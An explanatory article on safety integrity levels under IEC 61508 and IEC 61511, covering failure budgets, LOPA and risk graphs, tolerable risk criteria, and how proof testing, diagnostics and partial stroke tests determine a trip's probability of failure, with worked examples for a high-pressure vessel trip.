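# Safety integrity levels and failure budgets for automatic safety functions

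## What is a safety integrity level?

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependably an automatic protective function has to work. Refineries, chemical plants, oil platforms and railways rely on these functions to stop equipment before an accident, usually without a person approving the action. Each level sets a failure budget, which is the highest probability or rate of dangerous failure allowed for the function. The budget shrinks tenfold with each step up in level. The levels come from IEC 61508, a standard published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A companion standard, IEC 61511, applies them to the process industries, such as oil refining, chemicals and paper.

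### A high-pressure trip

A steel vessel receives gas from a pipeline whose pressure is higher than the vessel can withstand. An ordinary control valve keeps the vessel's pressure within its range. If that control fails, the pressure climbs and the vessel may rupture, so the plant adds separate protection consisting of a pressure transmitter, a logic solver and a shutdown valve. The transmitter measures the pressure and sends it as an electrical signal. The logic solver, typically a small dedicated computer, compares the signal with a fixed trip point. When the pressure passes that point, the logic solver cuts the power to a solenoid, which vents the air that holds the shutdown valve open, and a spring closes the valve to stop gas flowing into the vessel.

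This protective action, from transmitter to valve, is a safety instrumented function (SIF). The hardware and software that carry it out form a safety instrumented system (SIS), and one SIS often serves several SIFs that share a logic solver. A demand is an event that requires the function to act, which in this example is pressure rising past the trip point. The safe state is the condition the function brings the process to, which here means the inlet is closed and the vessel is isolated.

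Someone must write down what the trip has to do before anyone can grade its reliability. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of course slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian university NTNU, lists the response time, the range of conditions that count as a demand, and the behaviour on faults such as a loss of power or a signal outside its normal range. Better components cannot make up for a gap in this list. For example, if a vessel can burst in twenty seconds, a valve that takes thirty seconds to close will not protect it, however reliably the valve works.

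### How the trip can fail

A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act. For example, the line to the transmitter may plug, so the reading stays at an old value, or the valve stem may seize after months in one position. A safe failure sends the process to its safe state when there is no hazard. If the solenoid coil burns out, the valve closes and production stops although the pressure is normal. Engineers call this a spurious trip. Spurious trips cost money, but the SIL limits apply only to dangerous failures. Dangerous failures are also harder to notice, because an open valve looks the same whether or not it can still close. Plants therefore run periodic checks, called proof tests, to look for hidden dangerous failures.

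IEC 61508 also sorts failures by cause, into two categories. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation and occur at unpredictable times, as when a spring corrodes or a circuit burns out. Systematic failures come from a mistake in specification, design, installation or use, and recur whenever the same conditions recur. For example, if an engineer enters the trip point in the wrong units, the trip will fail at every demand until somebody corrects the setting.

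The two categories need different remedies. Replacing a corroded spring restores the valve, and engineers can use records from many similar valves to estimate how often springs corrode. But if a logic solver runs a faulty program, swapping in an identical unit with the same program leaves the fault in place, and an identical backup will fail in the same way at the same time.

Software has no parts that wear out, and under IEC 61508's definitions all of its failures are systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on the statistics behind the standard, accepts that a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time. It argues that statistics still have a place in judging software, though people often conclude otherwise, because the inputs that cause failures can arrive by chance. The failures then occur by chance too, even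 if the program's response to each input is fixed.

### The four levels

IEC 61508 gives every level two numerical bands, one for low-demand mode, where the process needs the function at most once a year, and one for high-demand or continuous mode, where it needs the function more often or all the time. The typical uses in the last column follow Lundteigen and Rausand.

| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high demand or continuous), per hour | Typical use |
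|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Process shutdown |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Process shutdown |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Last line of protection, such as isolating an oil well or keeping a pipeline from overpressure |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Mostly continuous functions, such as railway signalling |

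PFDavg is the average probability that the function fails dangerously when a demand comes. The high-pressure trip may sit idle for years, but it must work when the pressure rises. The standard therefore equates PFDavg with mean unavailability, roughly the share of time during which the function could not act if needed. The probability of failure is lowest just after a proof test and climbs as hidden failures accumulate, until the next test lowers it again. Plotted over time, this probability forms a sawtooth curve, and PFDavg is the curve's average height.

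The risk reduction factor is the inverse of PFDavg. If the trip has a PFDavg of 0.005, it makes rupture 200 times less frequent. With one demand every ten years and no other protection, that means one rupture in 2,000 years.

PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. The abbreviation comes from "probability of dangerous failure per hour", a name the standard no longer uses. PFH suits functions that have no idle time during which a fault could be harmless. For example, trains are already relying on a railway signalling function's output when it fails dangerously.

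One unit cannot serve for both modes, as an example shows. If a function breaks down dangerously once in fifty years on average and a yearly test finds the fault, each breakdown stays hidden for about half a year. The function is therefore out of order 1% of the time, and its PFDavg is about 0.01. With one demand every ten years, multiplying the demand rate by the PFDavg correctly gives one accident per thousand years. With weekly demands, the same multiplication gives 52 × 0.01 accidents a year, or about one every two years, which is impossible for a function that breaks down only once in fifty. The PFDavg assumes that a fault stays hidden for half a year, but with weekly demands it leads to an accident within days. Accidents then happen almost as often as breakdowns, so the figure to limit is the frequency of breakdowns.

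The two bands for each level are consistent with each other. Lundteigen and Rausand round a year to 10,000 hours and read SIL 2 as less than one failure in 100 demands for a low-demand function, and less than one failure in 100 years for a high-demand one. At one demand a year, where the two modes meet, these limits are the same.

The lower limits in the SIL 4 row restrict what anyone may claim for a single safety system, which is a PFDavg no lower than 10⁻⁵ or a PFH no lower than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They don't require a function to fail at least that often. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the standard's next edition, these limits represent what relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, can achieve at present, and simple systems may do better. There is no SIL 0, and the standard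 does not cover functions that need less than SIL 1.

Even below the cap, the strictest figures are hard to connect with experience. One failure in 100 million hours is one in more than 11,000 years. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* describes the term "frequency" as odd here, because these systems generally operate for far fewer hours.

### Hardware, systematic and software integrity

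A SIL specifies more than a band of failure probability. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that engineers use levels instead of stating only the probability because PFDavg and PFH mainly cover hardware, while a safety function can also fail through an error in its specification, program, installation or maintenance. A SIL requirement therefore has three parts.

- Hardware integrity concerns random hardware failures. The designer calculates PFDavg or PFH and shows that it lies within the band, and also shows that the arrangement of components satisfies separate limits on the design.
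- Systematic integrity concerns mistakes across the whole life of the system. The evidence is that people used suitable methods to avoid or control them, for example checklists for the specification, protection against unauthorised changes, and separation of equipment from heat and vibration.
- Software integrity covers the mistakes that lie in programs. The standard treats it as a branch of systematic integrity with its own lists of techniques, which include restricted programming languages, modular design, static analysis and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification).

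A safety function's level is limited by the requirement it meets at the lowest level. Suppose the calculation for the high-pressure trip gives a PFDavg of 4 × 10⁻⁴, inside the SIL 3 band, but the programmers used only the methods listed for SIL 2. The plant can claim at most SIL 2.

A safety integrity level combines two very different kinds of evidence. The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, and that the measures against them are based on industry experience and judgement. It nevertheless lets a plant treat the numerical target as achieved once the plant has met all the requirements. A claim of SIL 2 therefore rests on a calculation for random hardware failures and on a record of the methods used against design and software mistakes. The claim presumes that those methods keep the remaining failures negligible, but this presumption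 is not based on a count of failures for the particular trip.

A SIL also applies to a whole safety function. When a manufacturer advertises a "SIL 2 transmitter", this can only mean that the transmitter is suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, because a transmitter on its own protects nothing. The draft states explicitly that applying the standard to part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL.

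People also use the term at three points in a system's life, and its meaning can differ between them. The required SIL comes from the risk analysis. The claimed SIL is the designers' prediction before installation, based on analyses, checks and tests. The achieved SIL is the level that operating experience and failure reports support over the service life, which Lundteigen and Rausand put at typically 10 to 20 years. A trip whose claimed SIL was sound when it entered service can later fall short of it because of poor maintenance.

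### Where the standards came from and where they stand

Before the 1990s, safety codes for plants were mostly prescriptive. They specified which protective devices each kind of equipment had to have, and a plant complied by installing them. That approach works well for familiar equipment with few ways to fail, but it worked badly for the computers that were taking over protective functions from relays and pneumatic devices.

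IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in parts between 1998 and 2000. It regulates how engineers arrive at a design but does not prescribe the design itself. It also does not state which SIL a high-pressure trip needs, so the company running the plant has to derive that from the plant's hazards and the risk it regards as tolerable. The standard is generic, and IEC intended committees in each industry to base their own versions on it. Machinery has IEC 62061, nuclear power IEC 61513 and road vehicles ISO 26262. The version for the process industries, IEC 61511, followed in 2003. Broadly, manufacturers of transmitters and logic solvers work to IEC 61508, and the companies that combine these devices into a working trip and operate it work to IEC 61511.

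Edition 2 of IEC 61508, from 2010, was still the current edition in late 2026. Voting on all seven parts of Edition 3 ended on 13 November 2026, when IEC (2026) still listed Part 1 as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from a British-based industry group that takes part in the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

IEC's list of changes does not include the SIL bands, and the 2025 draft keeps the same caps on claims. Part 1 distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and "systematic capability", the grade given to a device for the care taken in its development. It also has more detailed requirements for staff competence and new requirements for the independence of those who check the work. Its scope now refers to artificial intelligence, human factors and security.

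The technical parts change more. Part 2, on hardware, has new requirements on diagnostic functions and on common cause failures, in which one cause disables several components together (IEC, 2026). The material on semiconductors moves to a new Part 2-1, which exida, a functional safety firm, puts at over 100 pages, compared with about 27 in Edition 2. Part 3, on software, gains requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and on programmers' support tools (IEC, 2026). Part 6 adds guidance on estimating failure rates from field experience with confidence intervals, and Part 7 has a revised annex on when a record of past use may count as evidence (IEC, 2026). For Part 5, which illustrates methods for choosing a SIL, IEC (2026) mentions only updated references and alignment with the other parts.

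IEC 61511 has been in its second edition since 2016. The United States adopted that edition as ISA-61511 in late 2017, according to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018). An earlier American version let owners keep older systems if they documented that the equipment was safe. Under the second edition, evaluating existing systems is part of a plant's regular safety management, and any change to them must meet the standard.

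A bundle of existing documents is also on sale as "IEC 61511:2026", although the name suggests a third edition. IEC (2026) dates it 13 February 2026, while the catalogue of the German publisher VDE Verlag (2026) gives June. It contains Part 1 of 2016 with its 2017 amendment, Parts 2 and 3 of 2016, and two technical reports from 2018 and 2020. Its requirements for process plants are the same ones that have applied since 2017.

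## How is each function's failure target set?

A company that has to derive the SIL for a function in its own plant can use the methods that IEC (2016) illustrates in the third part of IEC 61511. The basic calculation divides one frequency by another:

highest allowed PFDavg = tolerable accident frequency ÷ accident frequency without the function

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once every five years without protection. The company tolerates this once in 10,000 years, so protection must make it 2,000 times rarer. A single safety function would need a PFDavg below 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band. The company could instead combine a safety function that fails at most once in 100 demands with another kind of device, such as a mechanical relief valve, that fails at most once in 20. If the two devices fail independently,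 the probability that both fail on a demand is at most the same 5 × 10⁻⁴.

### Layer of protection analysis

Vessels rupture too rarely for a plant to count the accidents, so engineers estimate the accident frequency from the frequencies of more common events. The most rigorous method is a full quantitative risk assessment, but according to *On the use of LOPA and risk graphs for SIL determination* (2014), companies seldom use one for this purpose because it takes so much work. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety in the United States developed, is simpler. People who design, operate and maintain the plant carry it out in a workshop, starting from an earlier study of the plant's hazards.

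1. The team chooses one harmful outcome and notes how often the company would tolerate it.
2. It lists the initiating events, which are the equipment failures and human mistakes that could lead to that outcome, and estimates how often each one happens.
3. For each initiating event, it lists the independent protection layers. These are safeguards that could stop the accident on their own, whatever caused it and whether or not the other safeguards work. Each layer gets a probability of failing when needed.
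4. It adds conditional modifiers, which are the probabilities that an accident nobody stopped would actually cause the harm. Typical ones are the chance that leaking gas ignites and the chance that someone is nearby.
5. It multiplies the figures for each initiating event, adds up the results and compares the total with the tolerable frequency. If the total is too high, a safety instrumented function has to close the gap.

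*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British guide, writes the calculation as a sum over all initiating events:

f = Σ (F × E × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × M₁ × M₂ × …)

Here F is the frequency of the initiating event, the PFDs are those of the protection layers, and the Ms are the conditional modifiers. E is the probability of any other condition the accident requires, such as someone filling the tank at the time.

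The table applies the method to the high-pressure trip. The inputs are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each one for its own plant.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure control fails | 0.1 per year | 0.1 per year |
| Operators fail to respond to the high-pressure alarm | 1 time in 10 | 0.01 ruptures per year |
| Someone is close to the vessel | 20% of the time | 0.002 fatal events per year |
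| Company's tolerable frequency | 10⁻⁵ per year | 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.002 = 5 × 10⁻³ |

The trip's PFDavg must therefore be at most 5 × 10⁻³, which is a risk reduction factor of 200 and falls in the SIL 2 band. With the trip in place, the vessel would rupture about once in 20,000 years and kill someone about once in 100,000 years. The calculation assumes that control failure is the only cause, that the alarm still works when the control has failed, and that a rupture kills anyone nearby. If the team found a second cause with the same frequency and the same safeguards, the total would double and the PFDavg limit would fall to 2.5 × 10⁻³.

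The specification for the trip needs to state the target probability of failure as well as the SIL. A function that only just meets SIL 2 fails almost once in 100 demands, which would allow nearly twice as many deaths as the company tolerates.

### Who decides what risk is tolerable?

The figure of 10⁻⁵ per year reflects a decision about how much risk to accept. In Norway, companies make that decision themselves, because *The Management Regulations*, issued by the offshore safety regulator Havtil, require operators to set acceptance criteria for major accidents. Lundteigen reports that the offshore industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, once in 10,000 years. For each event that could cause such a loss, the limit is typically ten times stricter, or 10⁻⁵ per year. She points out that any such threshold implies accepting some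 deaths, however rare.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for nearly all workers, and the limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

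HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk from these installations, and ministers judged it to be only just tolerable after improvements.

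HSE calls all these figures guidelines and acknowledges that the upper limits "rarely bite", because the risks in most industries are well below them. In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000. The ALARP duty has more practical effect. It requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

If the person near the vessel were always the same worker, that worker's risk of death without the high-pressure trip would be 1 in 500 a year, twice HSE's limit. With the trip it would be 1 in 100,000, which is tolerable if no further reduction is reasonably practicable. A SIL 3 trip would fail a tenth as often. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so at one death per rupture the improvement would be worth about £180 over 20 years, far less than it would cost. But the company would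 still have to take cheap measures, such as moving a walkway away from the vessel. HSE treats cost-benefit calculations as only one input to a decision, and uses higher values for deaths that people particularly fear.

HSE (2025) is moving the framework to new web pages and reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

Companies can easily misapply these limits in a LOPA, because HSE's figures for individual risk cover everything that might kill a person at work, whereas a LOPA usually deals with one kind of accident. A worker exposed to 30 hazards, each with a 10⁻⁵ chance a year of killing that worker, faces a total risk of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* lists using an all-hazards target for a single event among the faults to avoid.

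### Risk graphs and fixed minimum levels

A risk graph replaces the multiplication with a decision tree. The team usually answers four questions: how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could escape, and how often the process would need the function. Each question has only a few answers, and each path ends at a SIL.

A risk graph is quick to use but coarse. In a common version, the boundary between rare and frequent exposure is 10% of the time, so a vessel with someone nearby 20% of the time counts the same as one with someone always nearby. The SIL at the end of a path matches the company's tolerable frequency only if someone has calibrated the graph to that frequency. *LOPA for SIL determination*, by the consultancy Primatech, calls risk graphs "seriously flawed" and recommends LOPA instead.

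Norway's offshore industry avoids most of these estimates for standard equipment. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020), known as Guideline 070, lists minimum SILs for common safety functions. The association derived these minimums from the reliability of typical designs, using industry failure data. It wanted companies to set requirements consistently and to compare new functions with ones that had already proved reliable. It also found risk-based methods hard to apply to functions that protect a whole installation, such as fire and gas detection.

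For a trip that detects high pressure and closes the inlet to process equipment, the Norwegian guideline requires SIL 1 with a PFDavg below 0.02, four times the LOPA target of 5 × 10⁻³. The guideline's limit is higher mainly because it assumes a conventional design, in which a mechanical relief valve can release the full flow if the trip fails. The vessel in the example has no relief valve, so the guideline's limit would not apply and the company would need a risk-based method. If the vessel had a relief valve that failed once in ten demands, the LOPA target would rise to 0.05, and the guideline's limit would be the stricter of the two.

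The reliability that the industry can achieve is not always enough for a particular site. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, now called Offshore Norge, therefore tells companies to check for unusual conditions, such as frequent demands or exceptionally severe consequences. It also requires a quantitative risk assessment of the whole facility, whether a company sets its targets with the minimum levels, a risk graph or LOPA. Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for the Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, now in its sixth revision, reports only minor adjustments from the previous one.

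### How far the estimates can be trusted

LOPA inputs are often accurate only to the nearest power of ten, and each SIL covers a tenfold range. Modest errors in the inputs can therefore move a function to a different level, as the trip example shows.

| Change to the example | Highest allowed PFDavg | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| All three inputs are twice as high | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
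| Operators get no credit for responding | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Half of the control failures also disable the alarm | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Someone is always near the vessel | 1 × 10⁻³ | Border of SIL 2 and SIL 3 |
| The company tolerates 10⁻⁴ fatal events per year | 5 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |

*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), written at HSE's laboratory, examined 15 LOPA studies, seven of them in detail. Fuel depot operators had submitted the studies to HSE after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield in England, where petrol had overflowed from a storage tank. Many of the studies took input figures from the tables in IEC 61511 without showing that they fitted the site. Two common choices were a control failure rate of about 0.1 per year and a 1 in 10 chance that a layer such as an operator's response to an alarm would fail, the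 same values as in the high-pressure example. Only one study tested how its result would change with different inputs, and it varied just one of them.

Many of the studies also failed to show that their protection layers were independent. Two layers often relied on the same level gauge or controller. Multiplying their failure probabilities is then wrong, because one fault may disable both. If the pressure control fails because its transmitter is stuck, an alarm that uses that transmitter will stay silent.

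*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* says that when a control system's failure starts the accident, a simple LOPA may count an alarm in that system as a protection layer only if the two are completely independent. A more detailed analysis may count one such layer if it shows sufficient independence, including separate sensors and final elements. Lundteigen adds that teams should not assume an ordinary control system fails less than one time in ten, since that would rate it as highly as a purpose-built safety function.

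Human response is especially hard to quantify. Chambers and colleagues reviewed one study that gave operators a 0.3 chance of missing an alarm, and found this reasonable for someone with no other tasks at the time. Using 0.3 for the trip would cut its allowed PFDavg to 1.7 × 10⁻³. The British guide's simplest approach gives operators no credit for responding to an alarm if their own mistake caused the problem. According to the guide, colleagues may also be reluctant to check each other's work.

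The figure for human presence has a similar weakness. Someone may be near the vessel 20% of the time on average, but an alarm may send an operator out to check it, which makes a death more likely just when the vessel is about to burst.

A team can also misjudge how bad the accident would be. According to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, analysts before Buncefield would probably have expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause a fire that killed at most one person on the site. Afterwards they had to assume an explosion that could damage occupied buildings. A more severe outcome has a lower tolerable frequency, so the target must be stricter even if every estimate of failure is correct.

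Defenders of LOPA reply that it is meant to be rough and compensates with cautious assumptions. The British guide ranks simple LOPA as more conservative than fault trees or full risk assessment, and advises switching to those methods when a case is too complex. It also warns that the assumptions of a detailed analysis are harder to keep valid over the years. This defence holds only if teams use cautious inputs, and many of the depot studies did not use them.

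Two of those studies show that the errors can either understate or overstate the risk. One company's LOPA for a jet fuel tank suggested that the tank needed no further protection. Chambers and colleagues found that the study might have counted the chance of a fatal injury twice, and that corrections could lead to a requirement of SIL 1 or higher. The company later decided to install a SIL 2 system. Another company took credit for staff training and emergency procedures, which together reduced the calculated risk by a factor of ten, equivalent to one SIL. The reviewers rejected both credits, but they thought some other figures were too pessimistic and accepted the company's choice of SIL 2 as reasonable.

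Eleven of the 15 studies recommended new or replacement SIL-rated safety systems. Chambers and colleagues broadly agreed with these recommendations, even though most of the studies needed significant improvement. Their review is stronger evidence that LOPA can reveal missing protection than that it can measure how reliable that protection must be.

A written LOPA at least records assumptions that the plant can check against experience. If the pressure control fails twice in the first five years, the assumed rate of 0.1 per year looks too low. At the observed rate of 0.4 per year, the trip's limit would fall from 5 × 10⁻³ to 1.25 × 10⁻³.

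## How do failure rates and testing determine the probability of failure?

The LOPA target allows the high-pressure trip to be out of order for at most 5 × 10⁻³ of the time. Whether a design meets this target depends on how often dangerous failures occur unnoticed (the dangerous undetected failure rate, λDU) and on how long they stay hidden, which depends on the proof test interval, τ.

### One component with perfect tests

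Suppose the shutdown valve has a constant failure rate, so that a working valve is as likely to fail in the next hour after five years as after a week. If the valve works at the start of a test interval, the probability that it has failed t hours later is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λDU·t) ≈ λDU·t

Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, uses the straight-line approximation while λDU·τ is below 0.1. PFDavg is the average of this probability between two tests:

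PFDavg ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λDU·t dt = λDU·τ/2

The same result follows without calculus, because each failure stays hidden for half the interval on average.

SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, estimates from offshore operating experience that shutdown valves have 2.3 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. At that rate, a single valve would fail this way about once in 50 years. Testing it yearly, or every 8,760 hours, gives a PFDavg of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 1.0 × 10⁻².

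| Valve test interval | PFDavg of the valve | Share of the trip's target |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 200% |
| Six months | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 100% |
| Three months | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 50% |

With yearly tests, the valve alone uses twice the budget for the whole trip. With half-yearly tests it uses the entire budget, leaving nothing for the transmitter and the logic solver, so the plant has to test quarterly or find another remedy. The exact exponential formula lowers the yearly figure by less than 1%, so the approximation does not explain the excess.

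The formula depends on optimistic assumptions about testing. Rausand and Lundteigen list three in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*: the test reproduces the conditions of a real demand, it reveals every hidden failure without causing new ones, and repair makes the component as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic but say they are sometimes realistic enough.

Assuming a constant failure rate is also easier to defend for electronics than for a valve, whose seals and springs wear. Lundteigen suggests treating the valve's rate as constant over a limited period, recalculating it from new failure records, and overhauling or replacing the valve when wear starts to become the main cause of failure.

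### Adding the transmitter and the logic solver

The trip fails if any one of its three parts fails. If the parts fail independently, the probability that the trip fails is

1 − (1 − PFD of transmitter) × (1 − PFD of logic solver) × (1 − PFD of valve)

When the three values are small, this is very nearly their sum. The 61508 Association's workshop presentation *SIL Calculations* (2024) has suitable rates for the other two parts. It uses 0.5 dangerous undetected failures per million hours for a pressure transmitter, and rates that add up to about 0.02 for a logic solver's input, processor and output modules.

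| Part | λDU per million hours | PFDavg, all parts tested yearly | PFDavg, valve tested quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | 0.5 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Logic solver | 0.02 | 0.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Valve | 2.3 | 10.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Whole trip | | 12.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻³ |

With quarterly valve tests, the trip barely meets its target. With half-yearly valve tests, the total would be 7.3 × 10⁻³, which is within the SIL 2 band but almost 50% more than the company can accept. A better logic solver would make little difference, since it contributes less than 2% of the total in the last column.

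These totals treat the valve, its actuator and its solenoid as one component with a rate of 2.3. The 61508 Association counts the solenoid separately, at 0.6 per million hours. Adding that rate to the example would raise the last total to about 5.4 × 10⁻³, and the trip would miss its target. The plant could meet the target again by testing every part quarterly, which would lower the total to 3.7 × 10⁻³.

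Plants commonly test different parts at different intervals. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Testing and Maintenance* that plants often split a proof test into sub-tests, for example one campaign for all the pressure transmitters on a site and another for all the emergency shutdown valves.

### What a proof test misses

A technician can test a pressure transmitter by applying pressure directly to its diaphragm. This shows that the transmitter responds, but it does not reveal a plugged line between the vessel and the transmitter. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a SINTEF handbook by Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), gives this example of a test that differs from a real demand. It also describes a valve that closes normally in a test but sticks in an emergency because its actuator is too weak to work against the full process pressure.

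Proof test coverage (PTC) is the share of hidden dangerous failures that a test reveals. The rest stay hidden until a real demand or until the plant overhauls or replaces the component. With T as the time between overhauls, the formula gains a second term:

PFDavg ≈ PTC·λDU·τ/2 + (1 − PTC)·λDU·T/2

Suppose the yearly valve test reveals 90% of hidden failures and the valve goes 20 years without an overhaul. The first term is 0.9 × 1.0 × 10⁻², or 0.9 × 10⁻². The second is 0.1 × 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ × 175,200 ÷ 2, or 2.0 × 10⁻². The valve's PFDavg is therefore 2.9 × 10⁻², almost three times the figure for perfect tests. The 10% of failures that the test misses account for more than two-thirds of this PFDavg because they stay hidden for an average of ten years instead of six months.

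More frequent tests do little about this. Quarterly tests with the same coverage would still leave the valve's probability of failure at 2.2 × 10⁻², and even daily tests could not bring it below 2.0 × 10⁻². A better test or an earlier overhaul would help more. With quarterly tests and 90% coverage, the plant would have to overhaul the valve about every 2.7 years to bring its own probability of failure down to 5 × 10⁻³.

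The 20-year average also does not show that the valve becomes steadily less reliable. In the first year, its average probability of failure is about 1.0 × 10⁻², the same as with perfect tests. By the twentieth year, it is nearly five times as high, although the valve may have passed every test.

The coverage figure therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the failure rate, and it is often less certain. For modern transmitters, the manufacturer's safety manual usually gives a test procedure with a coverage figure. Valves seldom come with a coverage figure because their uses vary so much. The 61508 Association shows how an engineer can estimate it by comparing the test with the ways similar valves have failed, as recorded in OREDA, a database of equipment failures in the petroleum industry. In its example, the test omits a leak check, and internal leakage makes up 15% of failures, so the coverage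 is 85%. This assumes that a visual inspection would reveal the 18% of failures listed only as "other". Without that assumption, the coverage would be 67%.

The same presentation calculates the effect on a complete function with three transmitters and two valves. With coverage of 90% for the transmitters, 98% for the logic solver and 85% for the valves, the risk reduction factor falls from 717 to 295.

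Hauge and colleagues instead add a fixed probability for failures that no proof test would reveal. This method suits faults present from the start, such as a programming error in a part of the logic that nobody tests. The coverage formula suits damage that accumulates, such as wear that makes the closed valve leak. Under that formula, an overhaul removes the missed failures, but it would not correct a programming error.

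### Automatic diagnostics

Many devices also test themselves while the plant runs. In *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand distinguishes two techniques. Reference diagnostics check one circuit against known properties, such as its voltage or signal timing. Comparison diagnostics check for differences between two or more units that should agree.

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that these automatic tests reveal. It excludes failures that only a proof test finds. If λD is the rate of all dangerous failures, then

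λDU = (1 − DC)·λD

The rates that the 61508 Association uses show how much the coverage varies between devices.

| Device | Detected, per million hours | Undetected, per million hours | Diagnostic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic processor | 1.28 | 0.005 | Over 99% |
| Pressure transmitter | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Shutdown valve | 0.3 | 1.5 | 17% |

Electronics work continuously, so a self-test can at any moment compare their output with the expected output. A shutdown valve's only task is to move, but it stands still in normal operation. Rausand and Lundteigen say diagnostics can reveal almost nothing about a valve while it stays open.

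The transmitter in the high-pressure trip has 1.3 dangerous failures per million hours. Without diagnostics, all of them would stay hidden until the yearly test, and the transmitter's PFDavg would be 5.7 × 10⁻³, more than the target for the whole trip. The valve's rate of 2.3 per million hours already excludes failures that diagnostics detect, so the plant cannot reduce it again by claiming diagnostic coverage.

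A detected failure still disables the function until someone repairs it or the system shuts the process down. If the process keeps running, the PFDavg is

PFDavg ≈ λDU·(τ/2 + repair time) + λDD·(repair time)

where λDD is the rate of detected dangerous failures. Lundteigen gives the example of a sensor with one undetected and three detected failures per million hours, yearly tests and repairs that take eight hours. Including the repairs raises its PFDavg only from 4.38 × 10⁻³ to 4.41 × 10⁻³. Equipment on the seabed can take months to retrieve, however. If each repair took three months, the same sensor would have a PFDavg of 1.3 × 10⁻², three times as high.

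Hauge and colleagues prefer to keep this known downtime separate from hidden failures. Operators who know that a trip is out of order can take precautions or stop the process, but they have no reason to do so when the failure is hidden.

### Partial stroke testing

Quarterly valve tests would bring the high-pressure trip within its target, but fully closing the valve cuts off the gas and may stop production. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that shutting a plant down and restarting it also carries risk. A partial stroke test avoids a shutdown by closing the valve only part of the way, typically 10% to 20%, and then reopening it. This shows whether the valve has stuck without disturbing the process.

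If partial strokes at interval τₚ reveal a share θ of the hidden failures and a full test reveals the rest, then

PFDavg ≈ θ·λDU·τₚ/2 + (1 − θ)·λDU·τ/2

If θ is 60%, adding monthly partial strokes to yearly full tests reduces the valve's PFDavg from 1.0 × 10⁻² to about 4.5 × 10⁻³. The valve alone is then within the target, but the whole trip, at 6.8 × 10⁻³, is not. With monthly partial strokes and half-yearly full tests, the valve's PFDavg is 2.5 × 10⁻³, the same as with quarterly full tests and no partial strokes. The partial strokes therefore let the plant close the valve completely twice a year instead of four times.

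The value of θ depends on how valves fail. Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example with failure shares based on OREDA data and expert judgement.

| Hidden failure | Share of failures | Share of these that a partial stroke can reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve does not start to move | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Valve starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Valve starts to move too late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
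| Valve takes too long to close | 24% | 70% | 17% |
| Valve leaks when closed | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 65% |

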